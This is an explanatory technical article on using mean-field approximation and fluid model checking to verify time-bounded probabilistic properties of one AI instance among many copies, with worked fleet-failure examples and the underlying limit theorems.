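# Checking the time-bounded behaviour of one AI instance among many: mean-field approximation and shared causes of failure

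## Agents, populations and time-bounded properties

Mean-field approximation, also called fluid approximation, models a very large population of interacting agents with a small set of differential equations that describe how the fraction of agents in each state changes over time. *Fluid Model Checking* (Bortolussi and Hillston, 2012) uses it to approximate the probability that a single agent in the population will do a certain thing within a fixed time. The agent might be a client that may time out while waiting for a server, an animal that may not survive, or a person trying to get out of a building in an emergency.

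The same question comes up for AI models. A developer trains a model once and then runs many copies at once. An instance is one running copy, with its own task and its own context (the text it is working from). In the mathematical model, the members of the population are agents, so an instance is one kind of agent. A company that runs a hundred thousand instances may want to know whether the probability that a given instance fails within 24 hours is below 0.15. This is a time-bounded property, which is a statement about what an agent does within a fixed time. Instances compete for servers, wait in the same queues and send each other messages, so one instance's probability of failure can depend on what the others are doing.

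Model checking tests such statements automatically. It needs a description from which a program can generate the system's states and transitions, and a property written in a formal logic (Hillston, 2016, *Model checking single agent behaviours by fluid approximation*).

### One agent as a Markov chain

The usual description is a continuous-time Markov chain, a random process that is in one of a finite number of states and jumps between them at random times. The chance of a jump depends only on the present state.

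Suppose an instance has two states, working and failed. A working instance fails at a rate of 0.005 per hour, and a failed one restarts at a rate of 0.5 per hour. A rate is a probability per unit of time, so over a short interval of h hours, a working instance fails with a probability of about 0.005 × h. On average, an instance works for 200 hours before it fails and takes two hours to restart.

An instance that is working now fails at least once in the next 24 hours with probability 1 − e^(−0.005 × 24), which is about 0.113. The probability that it is in the failed state at the end of that window is only about 0.01, because an instance that failed earlier has most likely restarted by then. A time-bounded property usually concerns the whole window, so 0.113 is the figure to compare with the threshold of 0.15.

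A real instance has far more than two conditions, because each different text in its context counts as a separate condition, so modellers group conditions into states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a scheme for doing this with agents built on large language models (LLMs). A state covers the progress of the task, the memory and the record of tool calls, and a transition is an action. Labels mark safety-relevant facts, for example that the agent has exposed personal data or overrun its budget. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a chain of this kind from recorded runs, with a statistical guarantee that the estimated probability of an unsafe run is probably close to the true one.

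*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether the next state of such a coarse chain depends only on the current one. It fits a chain with two final states, success and failure, and compares it with a chain whose next state also depends on the previous one. On held-out runs from seven controlled set-ups, the fitted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. This is good evidence for the fitting procedure but weaker evidence about agents in real use, because the paper leaves raw runs from standard agent benchmarks to future work. Both *ProbGuard* and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* measure time in steps, not hours, and neither models a population of agents.

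### Why a large population defeats exact checking

The small chain is enough for a single agent, in a population of any size, only if the agents don't affect each other. *Checking Individual Agent Behaviours in Markov Population Models by Fluid Approximation* (Bortolussi and Hillston, 2013) uses the example of a computer worm. Each computer in a network is susceptible, infected but dormant, infected and active, or patched. A susceptible computer catches the worm from outside the network at a constant rate, and from inside it at a rate proportional to the fraction of computers that are infected and active. Its risk therefore depends on the state of the whole network. The computer by itself is no longer a Markov chain, so an exact calculation has to follow the computer and the network together.

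The number of cases then gets out of hand. A full configuration lists the state of every agent, so N agents with n states each have n to the power N configurations. Three agents that can be working or failed have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If agents in the same state are interchangeable, it is enough to count how many are in each state, which leaves four cases: none failed, one, two or three. For N agents and n states the number of such counts is the binomial coefficient "N + n − 1 choose n − 1". With n fixed, this grows roughly like N to the power n − 1, far more slowly than the configurations do but still steeply. For the four-state worm model the figures are:

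| Computers | Full configurations | Counts by state | Counts by state, with one computer followed individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 286 | 880 |
| 100 | about 1.6 × 10^60 | 176,851 | 686,800 |
| 1,000 | about 1.1 × 10^602 | 167,668,501 | 668,668,000 |

The last column applies to questions about one computer. A model with four states is also small. With eight states and 1,000 agents, there are about 2 × 10^17 counts, and just storing one eight-byte number for each would take about 1.6 exabytes. Computer scientists call this rapid growth state-space explosion.

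Simulation avoids the storage, but each run still has to step through the events of the entire population and yields only one random history. To estimate how a single computer behaves in networks of 100 and 1,000 machines, Bortolussi and Hillston averaged over 10,000 samples, and they note that the computation required becomes extreme as the population increases.

Mean-field approximation instead describes the population by its occupancy measure, the fraction of agents in each possible state at a given time, which is each count divided by N. If 900 of 1,000 computers are susceptible, 60 dormant, 30 active and 10 patched, the occupancy measure is (0.9, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01). It has four entries however many computers are in the network. When one computer changes state, two of the entries change by 1/N, so in a larger network each change is smaller and the path of the occupancy measure looks smoother.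 The limit theorems behind the method justify approximating this path by the solution of a differential equation when N is large.

### Writing a property in symbols

The second input to model checking is the property. Continuous Stochastic Logic (CSL) is a formal language for statements about the probability and timing of events. Its time-bounded part has a short grammar, given here for time windows that start at once:

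```
φ ::= true | a | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | ¬φ | P⋈p (ψ)
ψ ::= X≤T φ | φ₁ U≤T φ₂
```

The formulas φ are true or false of a state. The simplest is an atomic label a, such as *failed*, which the modeller attaches to the states where it applies. The signs ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". The formulas ψ are true or false of a path, that is, of one possible history of the agent:

- `X≤T φ` ("next") holds if the agent's first jump comes within time T and leads to a state where φ is true.
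- `φ₁ U≤T φ₂` ("until") holds if φ₂ becomes true at some moment within time T and φ₁ is true at every moment before that.

The operator P joins the two levels. `P⋈p (ψ)` is true of a state if the total probability of the paths that start there and satisfy ψ is ⋈ p, where ⋈ stands for <, ≤, > or ≥. `F≤T φ` is short for `true U≤T φ` and means that φ is true at some point within time T. The abbreviation `G≤T φ` means that φ is true throughout that time.

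With time in hours, the sentence "the instance fails within 24 hours with probability below 0.15" becomes

`P<0.15 (F≤24 failed)`

In the two-state chain, the working state satisfies this formula because its probability, 0.113, is less than 0.15. The failed state does not satisfy it, because the label already holds there, so the probability is 1.

A sentence with two conditions needs the until operator. "With probability at least 0.9, the instance finishes its task within 8 hours and exposes no personal data before then" becomes

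`P≥0.9 (¬exposed U≤8 done)`

Formulas can also be nested. In the worm example, one property is that a computer gets its patch within a time T₁ and, at that point, has at least a given probability of staying uninfected for a further time T₂. When the population's occupancy measure is changing, that probability may be high enough for a computer patched early but not for one patched late, so whether a formula is true can depend on the time as well as on the state.

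Bortolussi and Hillston leave out the part of CSL that deals with long-run behaviour, because the limit theorems they rely on hold only up to a finite time. Their method can therefore check whether an instance will fail by tomorrow, but not whether it will ever fail.

### What copies of a model have in common

The mathematics so far is the same whatever the agents are. But copies of an AI model are an unusual population because they share so much.

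All instances of a model run on the same weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model responds to any input. Each instance also receives text. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, lists the user's request, a long system prompt from the provider, and a set of memories and tool instructions. Companies that build products on Claude typically add their own instructions in a system prompt, according to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. Instances inside one product therefore often have the same system prompt and tools, while instances in two different products may share little beyond the weights. When a developer replaces the weights, or a company edits its system prompt, the change can affect every instance that uses them.

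The request and the working context differ between instances. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's document, points out that instances have separate contexts and no common memory, and that many exist only briefly, to do one subtask without information about how it fits into the larger job. Even two instances with exactly the same input can produce different outputs, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities.

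Separate tasks and random draws make the instances less likely to fail together, but their shared weights make it more likely. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values that nobody intended, and that errors may be "duplicated across conversations".

### Identical is not the same as dependent

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their probabilities. For example, two tosses of a fair coin both land heads with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

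Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands heads one time in ten. Someone draws a coin blindly and tosses it twice. Each toss on its own still has probability 0.5 of heads, since either coin is equally likely. But the probability of two heads is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.41. The tosses are correlated because a head on the first makes it more likely that the coin is the one that favours heads, and therefore that the second toss is also a head. Their correlation is 0.64, on the standard scale where independent tosses have a correlation of 0 and tosses that always agree have a correlation of 1.

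Once we know which coin was drawn, the tosses are uncorrelated. If it is the coin that favours heads, each toss has probability 0.9 of heads regardless of the others. The draw from the bag is a shared cause, meaning a random factor that acts on many agents at once. The tosses are conditionally independent, meaning independent given the value of the shared cause.

Identical things can be independent. The tosses of a thousand coins from one mould, all known to land heads nine times in ten, are independent. Correlation appears when something they have in common is uncertain, for example a possible flaw in the weights shared by all copies of a model.

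Whether runs fail independently can make a large difference in practice. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* opens with a refund agent that succeeds in 72% of single runs, whose makers also track the probability that five runs all succeed. If the runs are independent and each has a 72% chance of success, that probability is 0.72 to the fifth power, about 0.19. If the runs always succeed or fail together, it is 0.72. The single-run figure is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. The paper assumes independent runs for the five-run probability and lists this among its assumptions.

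Mean-field checking also relies on a form of independence. It assumes that other agents affect a given agent only through the occupancy measure, and that the occupancy measure follows a fixed course. Does a time-bounded property that passes such a check still hold for one AI instance when all the others are copies of the same model and may fail for the same reason?

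## What the limit theorems prove about a single agent

Two theorems justify the assumptions of a mean-field check when the population is large. Kurtz's deterministic limit theorem is about the occupancy measure, and the fast simulation theorem is about one agent or a few. Neither theorem assumes that the agents are independent. The agents may interact all the time, but they become nearly independent because there are so many.

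### From counts to a differential equation

A population model lists the kinds of event, called transitions, that can change an agent's state. Each transition has an update rule, which specifies how many agents change state and how, and a rate, which depends on how many agents are currently in each state.

Each instance in a fleet of N is either working or failed. A failed instance restarts at a rate of 0.5 per hour, as before, but each failure now pushes extra work onto the remaining instances. A working instance therefore fails at a rate of 0.005 + 0.1x per hour, where x is the fraction of the fleet that has failed. If 20,000 of 100,000 instances are down just after an outage, x is 0.2 and each of the other 80,000 fails at a rate of 0.025 per hour. That gives 2,000 failures and 10,000 restarts per hour on average, so the number of failed instances is falling by 8,000 per hour and x by 0.08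 per hour.

This average rate of change of the occupancy measure is the drift, F. In a fleet of a million instances with the same fraction down, failures and restarts are both ten times as frequent, but the drift is still −0.08 per hour. It depends on x and not on N:

```
F(x) = (0.005 + 0.1x)(1 − x) − 0.5x
```

With more than two states, x is a list of fractions and the drift adds up the effects of all the transitions:

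```
F(x) = Σ v_τ f_τ(x)
```

Here v_τ is the change that one occurrence of transition τ makes to the counts, for example one fewer working instance and one more failed one. The function f_τ(x) is the transition's total rate divided by N, in the limit of large N. The mean-field limit is the solution of the differential equation

```
dx/dt = F(x),   x(0) = x₀
```

In the example, the solution starts at 0.2, falls to about 0.036 after five hours and levels off near 0.012.

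The classic result that connects such an equation to the random population comes from Kurtz (1970), in *Solutions of Ordinary Differential Equations as Limits of Pure Jump Markov Processes*. Write X_N(t) for the occupancy measure of a population of N agents at time t. In the version that Bortolussi and Hillston use, the initial value X_N(0) converges to a point x₀ as N grows. Then for every finite time T and every tolerance ε > 0,

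```
P( |X_N(t) − x(t)| > ε for some t ≤ T ) → 0   as N → ∞
```

Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point and the horizon is 24 hours. If the fleet is large enough, the failed fraction will almost certainly stay within one point of the solution for the full 24 hours. Closeness at only a single chosen moment would be too weak for most time-bounded properties.

### Why the noise averages out

Anderson and Kurtz (2015), in *Stochastic Analysis of Biochemical Systems*, give a short proof for chemical reactions, where the agents are molecules. It compares two equations:

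```
X_N(t) = X_N(0) + ∫₀ᵗ F(X_N(s)) ds + M_N(t)
x(t)   = x(0)   + ∫₀ᵗ F(x(s)) ds
```

The noise term M_N(t) is the accumulated difference between the jumps that happened and those expected on average from the rates. It is a martingale, which means its expected future change is always zero.

The noise is small because each jump changes the fractions by an amount of order 1/N, which adds only order 1/N² to the variance. Jumps come at a rate of order N, so the variance after a time t is of order t/N. Just after the outage, the fleet of 100,000 has 12,000 jumps per hour, and each changes the failed fraction by 0.00001. At that rate, the noise over an hour has a variance of 12,000 × 0.00001², or 0.0000012, and a standard deviation of about 0.11 percentage points. For a fleet of 1,000, the standard deviation would be about 1.1 points. Doob's inequality, a standard result, extends the estimate to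 a whole interval. It states that the expected square of the largest noise up to time t is at most four times the expected square of the noise at time t.

Small noise could still do damage if its effects built up. An unlucky run of failures raises x, a higher x raises the failure rate, and the population could drift away from the solution. To limit this, the proof requires F to be Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant K, the difference between F(x) and F(y) is never more than K times the distance between x and y. Subtracting one equation from the other then gives

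```
error(t) ≤ initial error + largest noise + K ∫₀ᵗ error(s) ds
```

Gronwall's inequality turns a bound of this form, in which the error appears on both sides, into an explicit one:

```
error(t) ≤ (initial error + largest noise) × e^(Kt)
```

For a fixed horizon T, e^(KT) is a constant, though possibly a large one. The part in brackets goes to zero as N grows, so the error does too, which proves the theorem.

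*Differential equation approximations for Markov chains* (Darling and Norris, 2008) uses a sharper estimate of the noise. In typical models, the resulting bound on the probability of straying by more than ε falls exponentially as N increases. But the constants are poor. Consider an epidemic in which an infected person would infect five others on average if everyone else were susceptible. The paper's formula bounds the probability that the infected or susceptible fraction strays by more than five percentage points within one average infectious period. This bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until the population reaches about 80 trillion.

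Darling and Norris call Gronwall's lemma "a blunt instrument". It allows for errors that grow as fast as the constant K permits, but in many systems, including this fleet, errors shrink. When the failed fraction is slightly above the solution, there are more restarts and fewer working instances left to fail, so the gap shrinks by about a third every hour. Gronwall's factor for this fleet over 24 hours is about two million. The theorem therefore proves that the approximation becomes exact in the limit, but its bound is a bad guide to how large the fleet has to be, and simulations are a better one.

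### The rates of a single agent

To follow one agent, we need the rate at which it changes state, but the model gives only the total rate for the population. If all agents in the same state are interchangeable, each has an equal share of the total, so we divide by the number of agents in that state.

Bortolussi and Hillston work this out for the computer worm. Each active infected computer sends messages to randomly chosen computers at a rate k. If X_s of the N computers are susceptible, a message reaches a susceptible one with probability X_s/N. With X_i active computers, the total rate of infection from inside the network is k × X_s × X_i/N. Dividing by X_s gives the rate for one susceptible computer, k × X_i/N, which depends on the fraction of computers that are active but not on how many are susceptible. They set k to 5, so a network of 1,000 computers with 900 susceptible and 30 active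 has 135 infections per unit of time in total, or 0.15 for each susceptible computer.

Queues work in the same way. Bortolussi and Hillston also model clients that wait for replies from a group of servers. The total reply rate is the lower of what the waiting clients can handle and what the ready servers can supply. Dividing this by the number of waiting clients gives the rate for one client, which is the lower of its own maximum rate and its share of the servers' capacity.

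These single-agent rates still depend on the actual occupancy measure, which is random. By Kurtz's theorem, this measure is close to x(t), and replacing it with x(t) gives a time-inhomogeneous Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state and the clock time. The chain has two states however large the fleet is. For an instance in the fleet, the failure rate becomes 0.005 + 0.1x(t), which is 0.025 per hour just after the outage, about 0.0086 five hours later and about 0.0062 after a day. The restart rate stays at 0.5.

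The fast simulation theorem justifies the replacement. Let Z_N(t) be the state of one agent in the real population and z(t) the state of the small chain. For every finite T,

```
P( Z_N(t) ≠ z(t) for some t ≤ T ) → 0   as N → ∞
```

Darling and Norris prove a version of this with explicit error bounds, using coupling. They construct the agent and the small chain from the same source of randomness, so that the two jump together as often as their rates allow. The two can then separate only at a rate equal to the difference between their rates. For example, if the agent's failure rate is 0.0255 at some moment and the chain's is 0.025, they fail together at a rate of 0.025, and the agent fails alone at a rate of 0.0005.

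If the failed fraction of the fleet stays within one percentage point of the solution, the failure rates of an instance and its small chain differ by at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per hour. The probability that their states differ at some point within 24 hours is then at most 24 × 0.001 = 0.024, plus the probability that the failed fraction moves more than one percentage point from the solution. Both terms shrink as the fleet grows, because larger fleets stay closer to the solution.

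For model checking, it matters that the two paths agree over the whole period. For any event determined by what the agent does up to time T, such as "fails twice within an hour, then finishes its task", the probability in the real population differs from the probability in the small chain by at most the probability that the two paths separate before T.

A single agent stays random even as the population becomes deterministic, because the agent's jumps don't shrink as the fleet grows. When an instance fails, the failed fraction of the fleet changes by only 1/N, but the instance itself goes all the way from working to failed. It also doesn't jump much more often in a larger fleet, so its randomness doesn't average out. In the solution, the failed fraction after a day is about 1.2%, which is also the probability that an instance picked at random at that moment is down.

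### Why a few agents become independent

The same argument works for several agents at once. Bortolussi and Hillston state the theorem for any fixed number k of agents, which behave like k independent copies of the small chain as the population grows. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, a name that comes from Mark Kac, where "chaos" means independence. Guérin (2026) explains in *Stochastic interacting particle systems* that the agents start out independent and become dependent through interaction, but a fixed few evolve independently in the limit as the population grows to infinity.

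Sznitman (1991), *Topics in propagation of chaos*, is a standard reference. Guérin begins with Sznitman's "laboratory example", in which N particles move through space. Each particle has its own random jitter and is pushed by the average of its interactions with all the particles. Every particle therefore affects every other one directly, but each has a weight of only 1/N in the average, and as N goes to infinity the average no longer depends on chance.

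Two agents in a large population can affect each other directly or through the occupancy measure. With even mixing, the probability that two given agents meet within a fixed time is of order 1/N, so direct contact becomes negligible as N grows. The occupancy measure affects both agents, but in the limit it follows a known course, so it creates no correlation between them. For example, all the instances in the fleet are more likely to fail just after the outage, but if we already know about the outage, one instance's failure gives us almost no further information about another.

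A short calculation connects this to Kurtz's theorem. Let p be the probability that a given agent is in the failed state at a certain time. Let C be the covariance between two agents, which is the probability that both are in the failed state minus p². If all agents are statistically alike, the variance of the failed fraction is

```
Var(failed fraction) = p(1 − p)/N + (1 − 1/N) × C
```

The part with p disappears as N grows, which leaves C, so the failed fraction settles on a fixed value exactly when the covariance between two agents goes to zero. *Chaoticity for multiclass systems and exchangeability within classes* gives the general version, in which agents become independent in the limit if and only if their occupancy measure obeys a law of large numbers.

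The theory thus derives independence rather than assuming it. Kurtz's theorem shows that the occupancy measure of interacting agents converges to a deterministic path as their number grows, and the independence of any few agents follows. The model does make a weaker assumption, that given the current occupancy measure, each jump is a separate random event involving only a few agents.

The calculation also depends on the agents being exchangeable, which means that swapping their labels leaves all the joint probabilities unchanged. Guérin calls this assumption crucial because it lets one agent represent the rest. The theorem was made for identical agents, so the fact that the instances are copies of one model is no objection to a mean-field check.

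The result covers a fixed few agents, not the whole population. In Darling and Norris's epidemic, the probability that k people depart from their k independent chains is at most a constant times k√(log N/N), which is useful only when k is much smaller than √N. Weak correlations can add up across a fleet. Anderson and Kurtz derive an equation for the random fluctuations that remain around the mean-field limit. For the fleet of 100,000 instances, once the effects of the outage have passed, it implies a correlation of about 0.0000024 between any two instances. This is far too small to matter for one instance or ten, but the fleet has about five billion pairs, which together raise the variance of the number of failed instances by about 24%. The standard deviation is therefore about 39 instances, compared with 35 under full independence.

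### What the proofs assume

Each of the following assumptions does a particular job in the argument.

1. **A fixed number of agents per transition.** This number must not grow with the population. The estimate of the noise relies on it, because it keeps every jump in the occupancy measure to a size of order 1/N. An update that changed the state of a tenth of all instances at once would cause a jump of about 0.1 in a fleet of any size. An event may still affect everyone if it affects each agent only slightly. Andreis, Dai Pra and Fischer (2017), in *McKean-Vlasov limit for interacting systems with simultaneous jumps*, study systems such as networks of neurons, in which one agent's jump also shifts all the others, each by an amount of order 1/N. They prove that propagation of chaos still holds.

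2. **Lipschitz rates that depend only on the occupancy measure.** The Lipschitz condition supplies the constant K in Gronwall's inequality. Because the rates depend on nothing else, the drift is a fixed function of x, and the equation has one solution from each starting point. A hidden flaw in the shared weights, present or absent by chance, would be an additional influence on the rates. The single-agent rates must also be Lipschitz, and they can fail to be even when the total rate looks harmless. Suppose a repair service restarts instances at a total rate of 0.01 × N per hour whenever any are down, however few. Divided among the failed instances, that rate grows without limit as the failed fraction approaches zero.

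3. **Initial fractions that converge to one fixed point.** This makes the initial error in Gronwall's inequality disappear. If chance decides whether the fleet starts with 1% or 20% of its instances down, there are two possible solutions, and a larger fleet does not remove the uncertainty about which one applies. For several agents to become independent, their own starting states must also be independent in the limit, as Andreis and colleagues require in their definition of propagation of chaos.

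4. **Even mixing.** Agents in the same state must be interchangeable, and each must be equally likely to interact with any other. The model needs this before the proof begins, because otherwise counts would not be enough to describe the population. It also justifies taking X_s/N as the probability that a message reaches a susceptible computer, and dividing a total rate equally among agents. A population may still contain several kinds of agent. Bortolussi and Hillston give each kind its own set of states and allow no moves between the sets, so a modeller could treat the instances in two different products as two kinds.

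5. **A finite horizon, fixed before the population grows.** The bound on the variance of the noise increases in proportion to T, and Gronwall's factor e^(KT) increases exponentially. Over an unlimited time, the bound would be infinite for every N.

Instances start and finish all the time, and Bortolussi and Hillston note that both theorems still hold when agents enter and leave the population, although the formulas are simpler when the number of agents is constant. For a single agent, leaving becomes one extra state from which it never returns.

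## How a time-bounded property is checked

Bortolussi and Hillston check a property on the small chain from the fast simulation theorem instead of on the whole population. Their procedure resembles the standard one for chains with constant rates, but it has to allow for rates that change over time.

As an example, take a new fleet in which all N instances start out clean. A clean instance can turn faulty by itself, or because a faulty instance has passed it bad material. Its hourly rate of turning faulty is a + b·f(t), where f(t) is the faulty fraction of the fleet at time t, a = 0.001 and b = 0.1. Nobody repairs the faulty instances. Given the current value of f, each fault is a separate random event, so the fleet meets the assumptions of the limit theorems. The property is "the instance turns faulty within 24 hours with probability below 0.15", or

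`P<0.15 (F≤24 faulty)`

Does a clean instance satisfy it at time 0?

### The calculation for one starting time

The procedure begins with the population. A fraction 1 − f of the fleet is clean, and each clean instance turns faulty at rate a + b·f, so the fluid equation is

```
df/dt = (a + b·f)(1 − f),   f(0) = 0
```

Dividing both sides by (a + b·f)(1 − f) and integrating gives

```
(a + b·f) / (1 − f) = a·e^((a+b)t)
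```

and solving this for f gives

```
f(t) = a(e^((a+b)t) − 1) / (b + a·e^((a+b)t))
```

Most models have no neat formula like this, and a numerical solver does the work.

The next step is to build the chain for a single instance. Its rates go into a matrix Q(t), with one row for each state the instance can leave and one column for each state it can enter. The entries on the diagonal are minus the total rate of leaving:

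```
               to clean          to faulty
from clean     −(a + b·f(t))     a + b·f(t)
from faulty    0                 0
```

Inserting the solution for f gives a rate of turning faulty that rises from 0.001 per hour at launch to about 0.0033 after 12 hours and 0.0102 after 24.

For an until formula `φ₁ U≤T φ₂`, the goal states are those where φ₂ is true, and the unsafe states are those where both φ₁ and φ₂ are false. In `P≥0.9 (¬exposed U≤8 done)`, for example, *done* marks the goal states and *exposed* the unsafe ones. The procedure makes all of these states absorbing by setting their outgoing rates to zero. An agent that reaches a goal state then stays there, so the probability of having reached the goal within time T equals the probability of being in a goal state at time T. An agent that enters an unsafe state also stays there and never counts as a success.

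In the fleet, *faulty* is the goal, no state is unsafe, and the faulty state is already absorbing, so making it absorbing changes nothing. The step makes a large difference when instances can recover. In the earlier two-state chain, setting the restart rate to zero raises the probability of being down after 24 hours from 0.01 to 0.113. The higher figure is the probability of failing at least once in that time.

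The Kolmogorov forward equation then gives the probabilities. Let Π(t₀, t) be the matrix whose entries are the probabilities of being in each state at time t, for each possible state at time t₀. It satisfies

```
dΠ(t₀, t)/dt = Π(t₀, t) Q(t)
```

and starts as the identity matrix, because no time has passed. For an instance that is clean at time 0, let p(t) be the probability that it is still clean at time t. The equation reduces to

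```
dp/dt = −(a + b·f(t)) p,   p(0) = 1
```

The clean fraction of the fleet, 1 − f(t), obeys exactly the same equation from the same starting value, so p(t) = 1 − f(t). The probability of a fault within 24 hours is therefore f(24). Here (a + b) × 24 is 2.424 and e^2.424 is about 11.29, which gives

```
f(24) = 0.001 × 10.29 / (0.1 + 0.01129) ≈ 0.0925
```

The probability of 0.0925 is below the threshold of 0.15, so the formula is true. If nothing spread between instances (b = 0), the probability would be 0.024, so most of the risk to each instance comes from the others.

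The single-agent probability equals the faulty fraction here only because all instances start without faults and none recovers. If operators repaired faulty instances, f(24) would be the fraction faulty at that moment, and the probability that an instance had developed at least one fault by then would have to be calculated separately.

These steps do not involve N. An agent with n states needs n equations for the population and at most about n² more for the probabilities. In the worm model, Bortolussi and Hillston took about 0.05 seconds to compute the probability that a computer gets its patch before it catches the worm. Estimating the same probability from 10,000 simulated runs took about 5 seconds for 100 computers and 20 seconds for 1,000. One run of the solver to T also gives the probability for every shorter horizon, because the solver passes through them all.

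Formulas with the next operator need a different calculation. To satisfy `X≤T φ`, the agent's first jump must come within time T and end in a state where φ is true. The probability is an integral over the possible times of that jump:

```
∫₀ᵀ (rate into φ-states at time t) × (probability of no jump before t) dt
```

### Why the starting time matters

For a chain with constant rates, the probability of a fault in the next 24 hours is the same whenever the 24 hours begin. In the fleet it rises, because a clean instance has more faulty neighbours later on. For an instance that is still clean at time t, it is

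```
P(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t + 24)) / (1 − f(t))
```

| Hours since launch | Faulty fraction of the fleet | Probability that a clean instance turns faulty in the next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.2% |
| 5.5 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 12 | 2.3% | 25% |
| 24 | 9.2% | 51% |
| 48 | 56% | 85% |

The formula is true of a clean instance for about the first five and a half hours and false after that, even though the instance itself has not changed. An operator who checks the property at launch and assumes it also holds for the following day's work would be wrong.

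Solving the forward equation afresh for every possible starting time would be slow. Bortolussi and Hillston instead derive an equation that slides the whole window of length T forward:

```
dΠ(t, t+T)/dt = −Q(t) Π(t, t+T) + Π(t, t+T) Q(t+T)
```

The first term removes the effect of the moment leaving the start of the window, and the second adds the effect of the moment entering at the end. In the fleet, r(t) is the rate at which clean instances turn faulty, and S(t) is the probability that an instance clean at time t stays clean for 24 hours. The equation then becomes dS/dt = (r(t) − r(t+24)) × S(t). Because r is rising, r(t+24) is larger than r(t), so S falls.

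The solution is a curve of probability against starting time. The program looks for the times when the curve crosses the threshold and stores them as a list. The formula's truth value does not change between consecutive crossings.

### Goal sets that change with time

The list of crossings is needed when one probability formula sits inside another. Suppose the operator wants a warning before an instance's risk gets too high:

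`P<0.05 (F≤5 (P≥0.15 (F≤24 faulty)))`

This property holds if the probability is below 0.05 that, at some point in the next five hours, the instance will face a risk of at least 0.15 of being faulty within a further 24 hours. The check starts with the inner formula, which requires that risk to be at least 0.15. A faulty instance always satisfies it because its risk is 1. A clean instance satisfies it only from about 5.5 hours after launch. The outer formula's goal set therefore contains only the faulty state until then and both states afterwards.

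For an instance that is clean at launch, the probability of reaching the goal within five hours is f(5), about 0.6%, so the formula is true. With a six-hour horizon, the probability is 100% and the formula is false. The probability jumps from 0.7% to 100% as the horizon passes 5.5 hours, because every clean instance becomes a goal instance at that moment without changing state.

The algorithm handles such jumps by giving each state a second, absorbing copy, which collects the runs that have already reached the goal. While the goal and unsafe sets stay the same, the program integrates the forward equation and sends every transition into a goal state to that state's copy. It stops at each switch and adjusts the probabilities:

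- When a state becomes a goal state, the program moves all the probability in that state to the copy.
- When a state stops being a goal state, the program directs later arrivals to the ordinary state again.
- When a safe state becomes unsafe, the program discards the probability in it, because those runs can no longer succeed.
- When an unsafe state becomes safe, the program restores the state's outgoing rates.

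The worm model has a jump of this kind. Bortolussi and Hillston ask how likely a computer is to reach a state where it is patched and has a probability of at least 0.97 of staying uninfected for another 10 units of time. Early in the epidemic, so many machines spread the worm that even a patched computer falls short of 0.97 until time 81.8. The probability of reaching such a state is therefore zero for every horizon shorter than 81.8, and at 81.8 it jumps to the probability that the computer is patched at that moment.

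Each level of nesting can multiply the number of switches, and Bortolussi and Hillston's upper bound on the running time grows exponentially with the depth of the formula. They do not expect running times that long in practice. When the solution of the fluid equation settles, the rates become nearly constant and the switching stops. In the worm example, the inner formula switches once.

### The correctness theorem

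So far the procedure has established facts about the small chain. What the operator cares about is an instance in a real, finite fleet. Bortolussi and Hillston connect the two with a theorem that applies to robust formulas. If φ is robust, and the rates are piecewise analytic functions of time, there is a population size N₀ such that

```
for every N ≥ N₀:   one agent among N satisfies φ at time 0  ⇔  the small chain satisfies φ at time 0
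```

The equivalence holds for every starting state of the agent. A function is piecewise analytic if the time axis can be divided into finitely many intervals and the function is locally equal to a power series on each one. Polynomials and exponentials are piecewise analytic, as are the queueing rates in the client-server model, which are determined by the smaller of two quantities.

The proof is short for a formula without nesting. By the fast simulation theorem, the agent's probability of satisfying the path formula converges to the small chain's probability as N grows. In the fleet, the small chain's probability is 0.0925 and the threshold is 0.15, so the verdict is the same for both if their probabilities differ by less than 0.0575.

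For this fleet we can say more. The average faulty fraction m of a finite fleet obeys

```
dm/dt = (a + b·m)(1 − m) − b × (variance of the faulty fraction)
```

The fluid equation lacks the last term, which can only slow the growth of m. An instance in a finite fleet is therefore always slightly less likely to turn faulty than the small chain is. The difference is about 0.07 percentage points for 1,000 instances. Since the formula is true in the limit, it is also true for a fleet of any size. Most models can't be checked this way. The theorem guarantees that a large enough population size, N₀, exists, but the operator can't use it to determine whether the fleet is that large. Bortolussi and Hillston say that characterising N₀ is extremely difficult.

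A nested formula adds another source of error, because the truth value of an inner formula may change at a slightly different time in the finite population than in the limit. The gap between the two times shrinks as N grows, and an agent seldom jumps during a short gap. If the times differ by six minutes and the agent's jump rate never exceeds 0.101 per hour, the probability that it jumps between them is at most about 1%. Bortolussi and Hillston apply this argument to the innermost formulas first and then work outward.

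To make it work, they need three conditions, which together define a robust formula:

1. Moving the probability thresholds slightly does not change the truth of the formula at time 0.
2. Each inner probability formula switches only finitely often. Each time, the probability cuts cleanly through the threshold or jumps across it, and never merely touches it.
3. Inner formulas that stand side by side, in an "and" or an until, never switch for the same state at the same moment.

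The nested fleet formula is robust with a horizon of five or six hours, but not with one that ends exactly at the switch. In that case, a tiny change in the inner threshold would move the switch past the end of the horizon and reverse the answer.

The theorem also needs a definition of when one agent in a finite population satisfies a nested formula. A standard model checker tracks the agent and the population together and evaluates the inner formula separately for each configuration of the population. Bortolussi and Hillston's main theorem instead averages over the configurations that the population might be in at that time. The two definitions can give different answers for a small fleet. A further theorem shows that they agree for robust formulas once N is large enough, because the occupancy measure then stays close to a single known trajectory and the configurations being averaged are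 nearly the same.

### Thresholds that defeat the check

Suppose the operator calculates f(24) and uses that exact value as the threshold. The probability in the small chain then equals the threshold, so "below the threshold" is false there, but it is true in every finite fleet, where the probability is a little lower. The two verdicts disagree for every N, however close the probabilities become.

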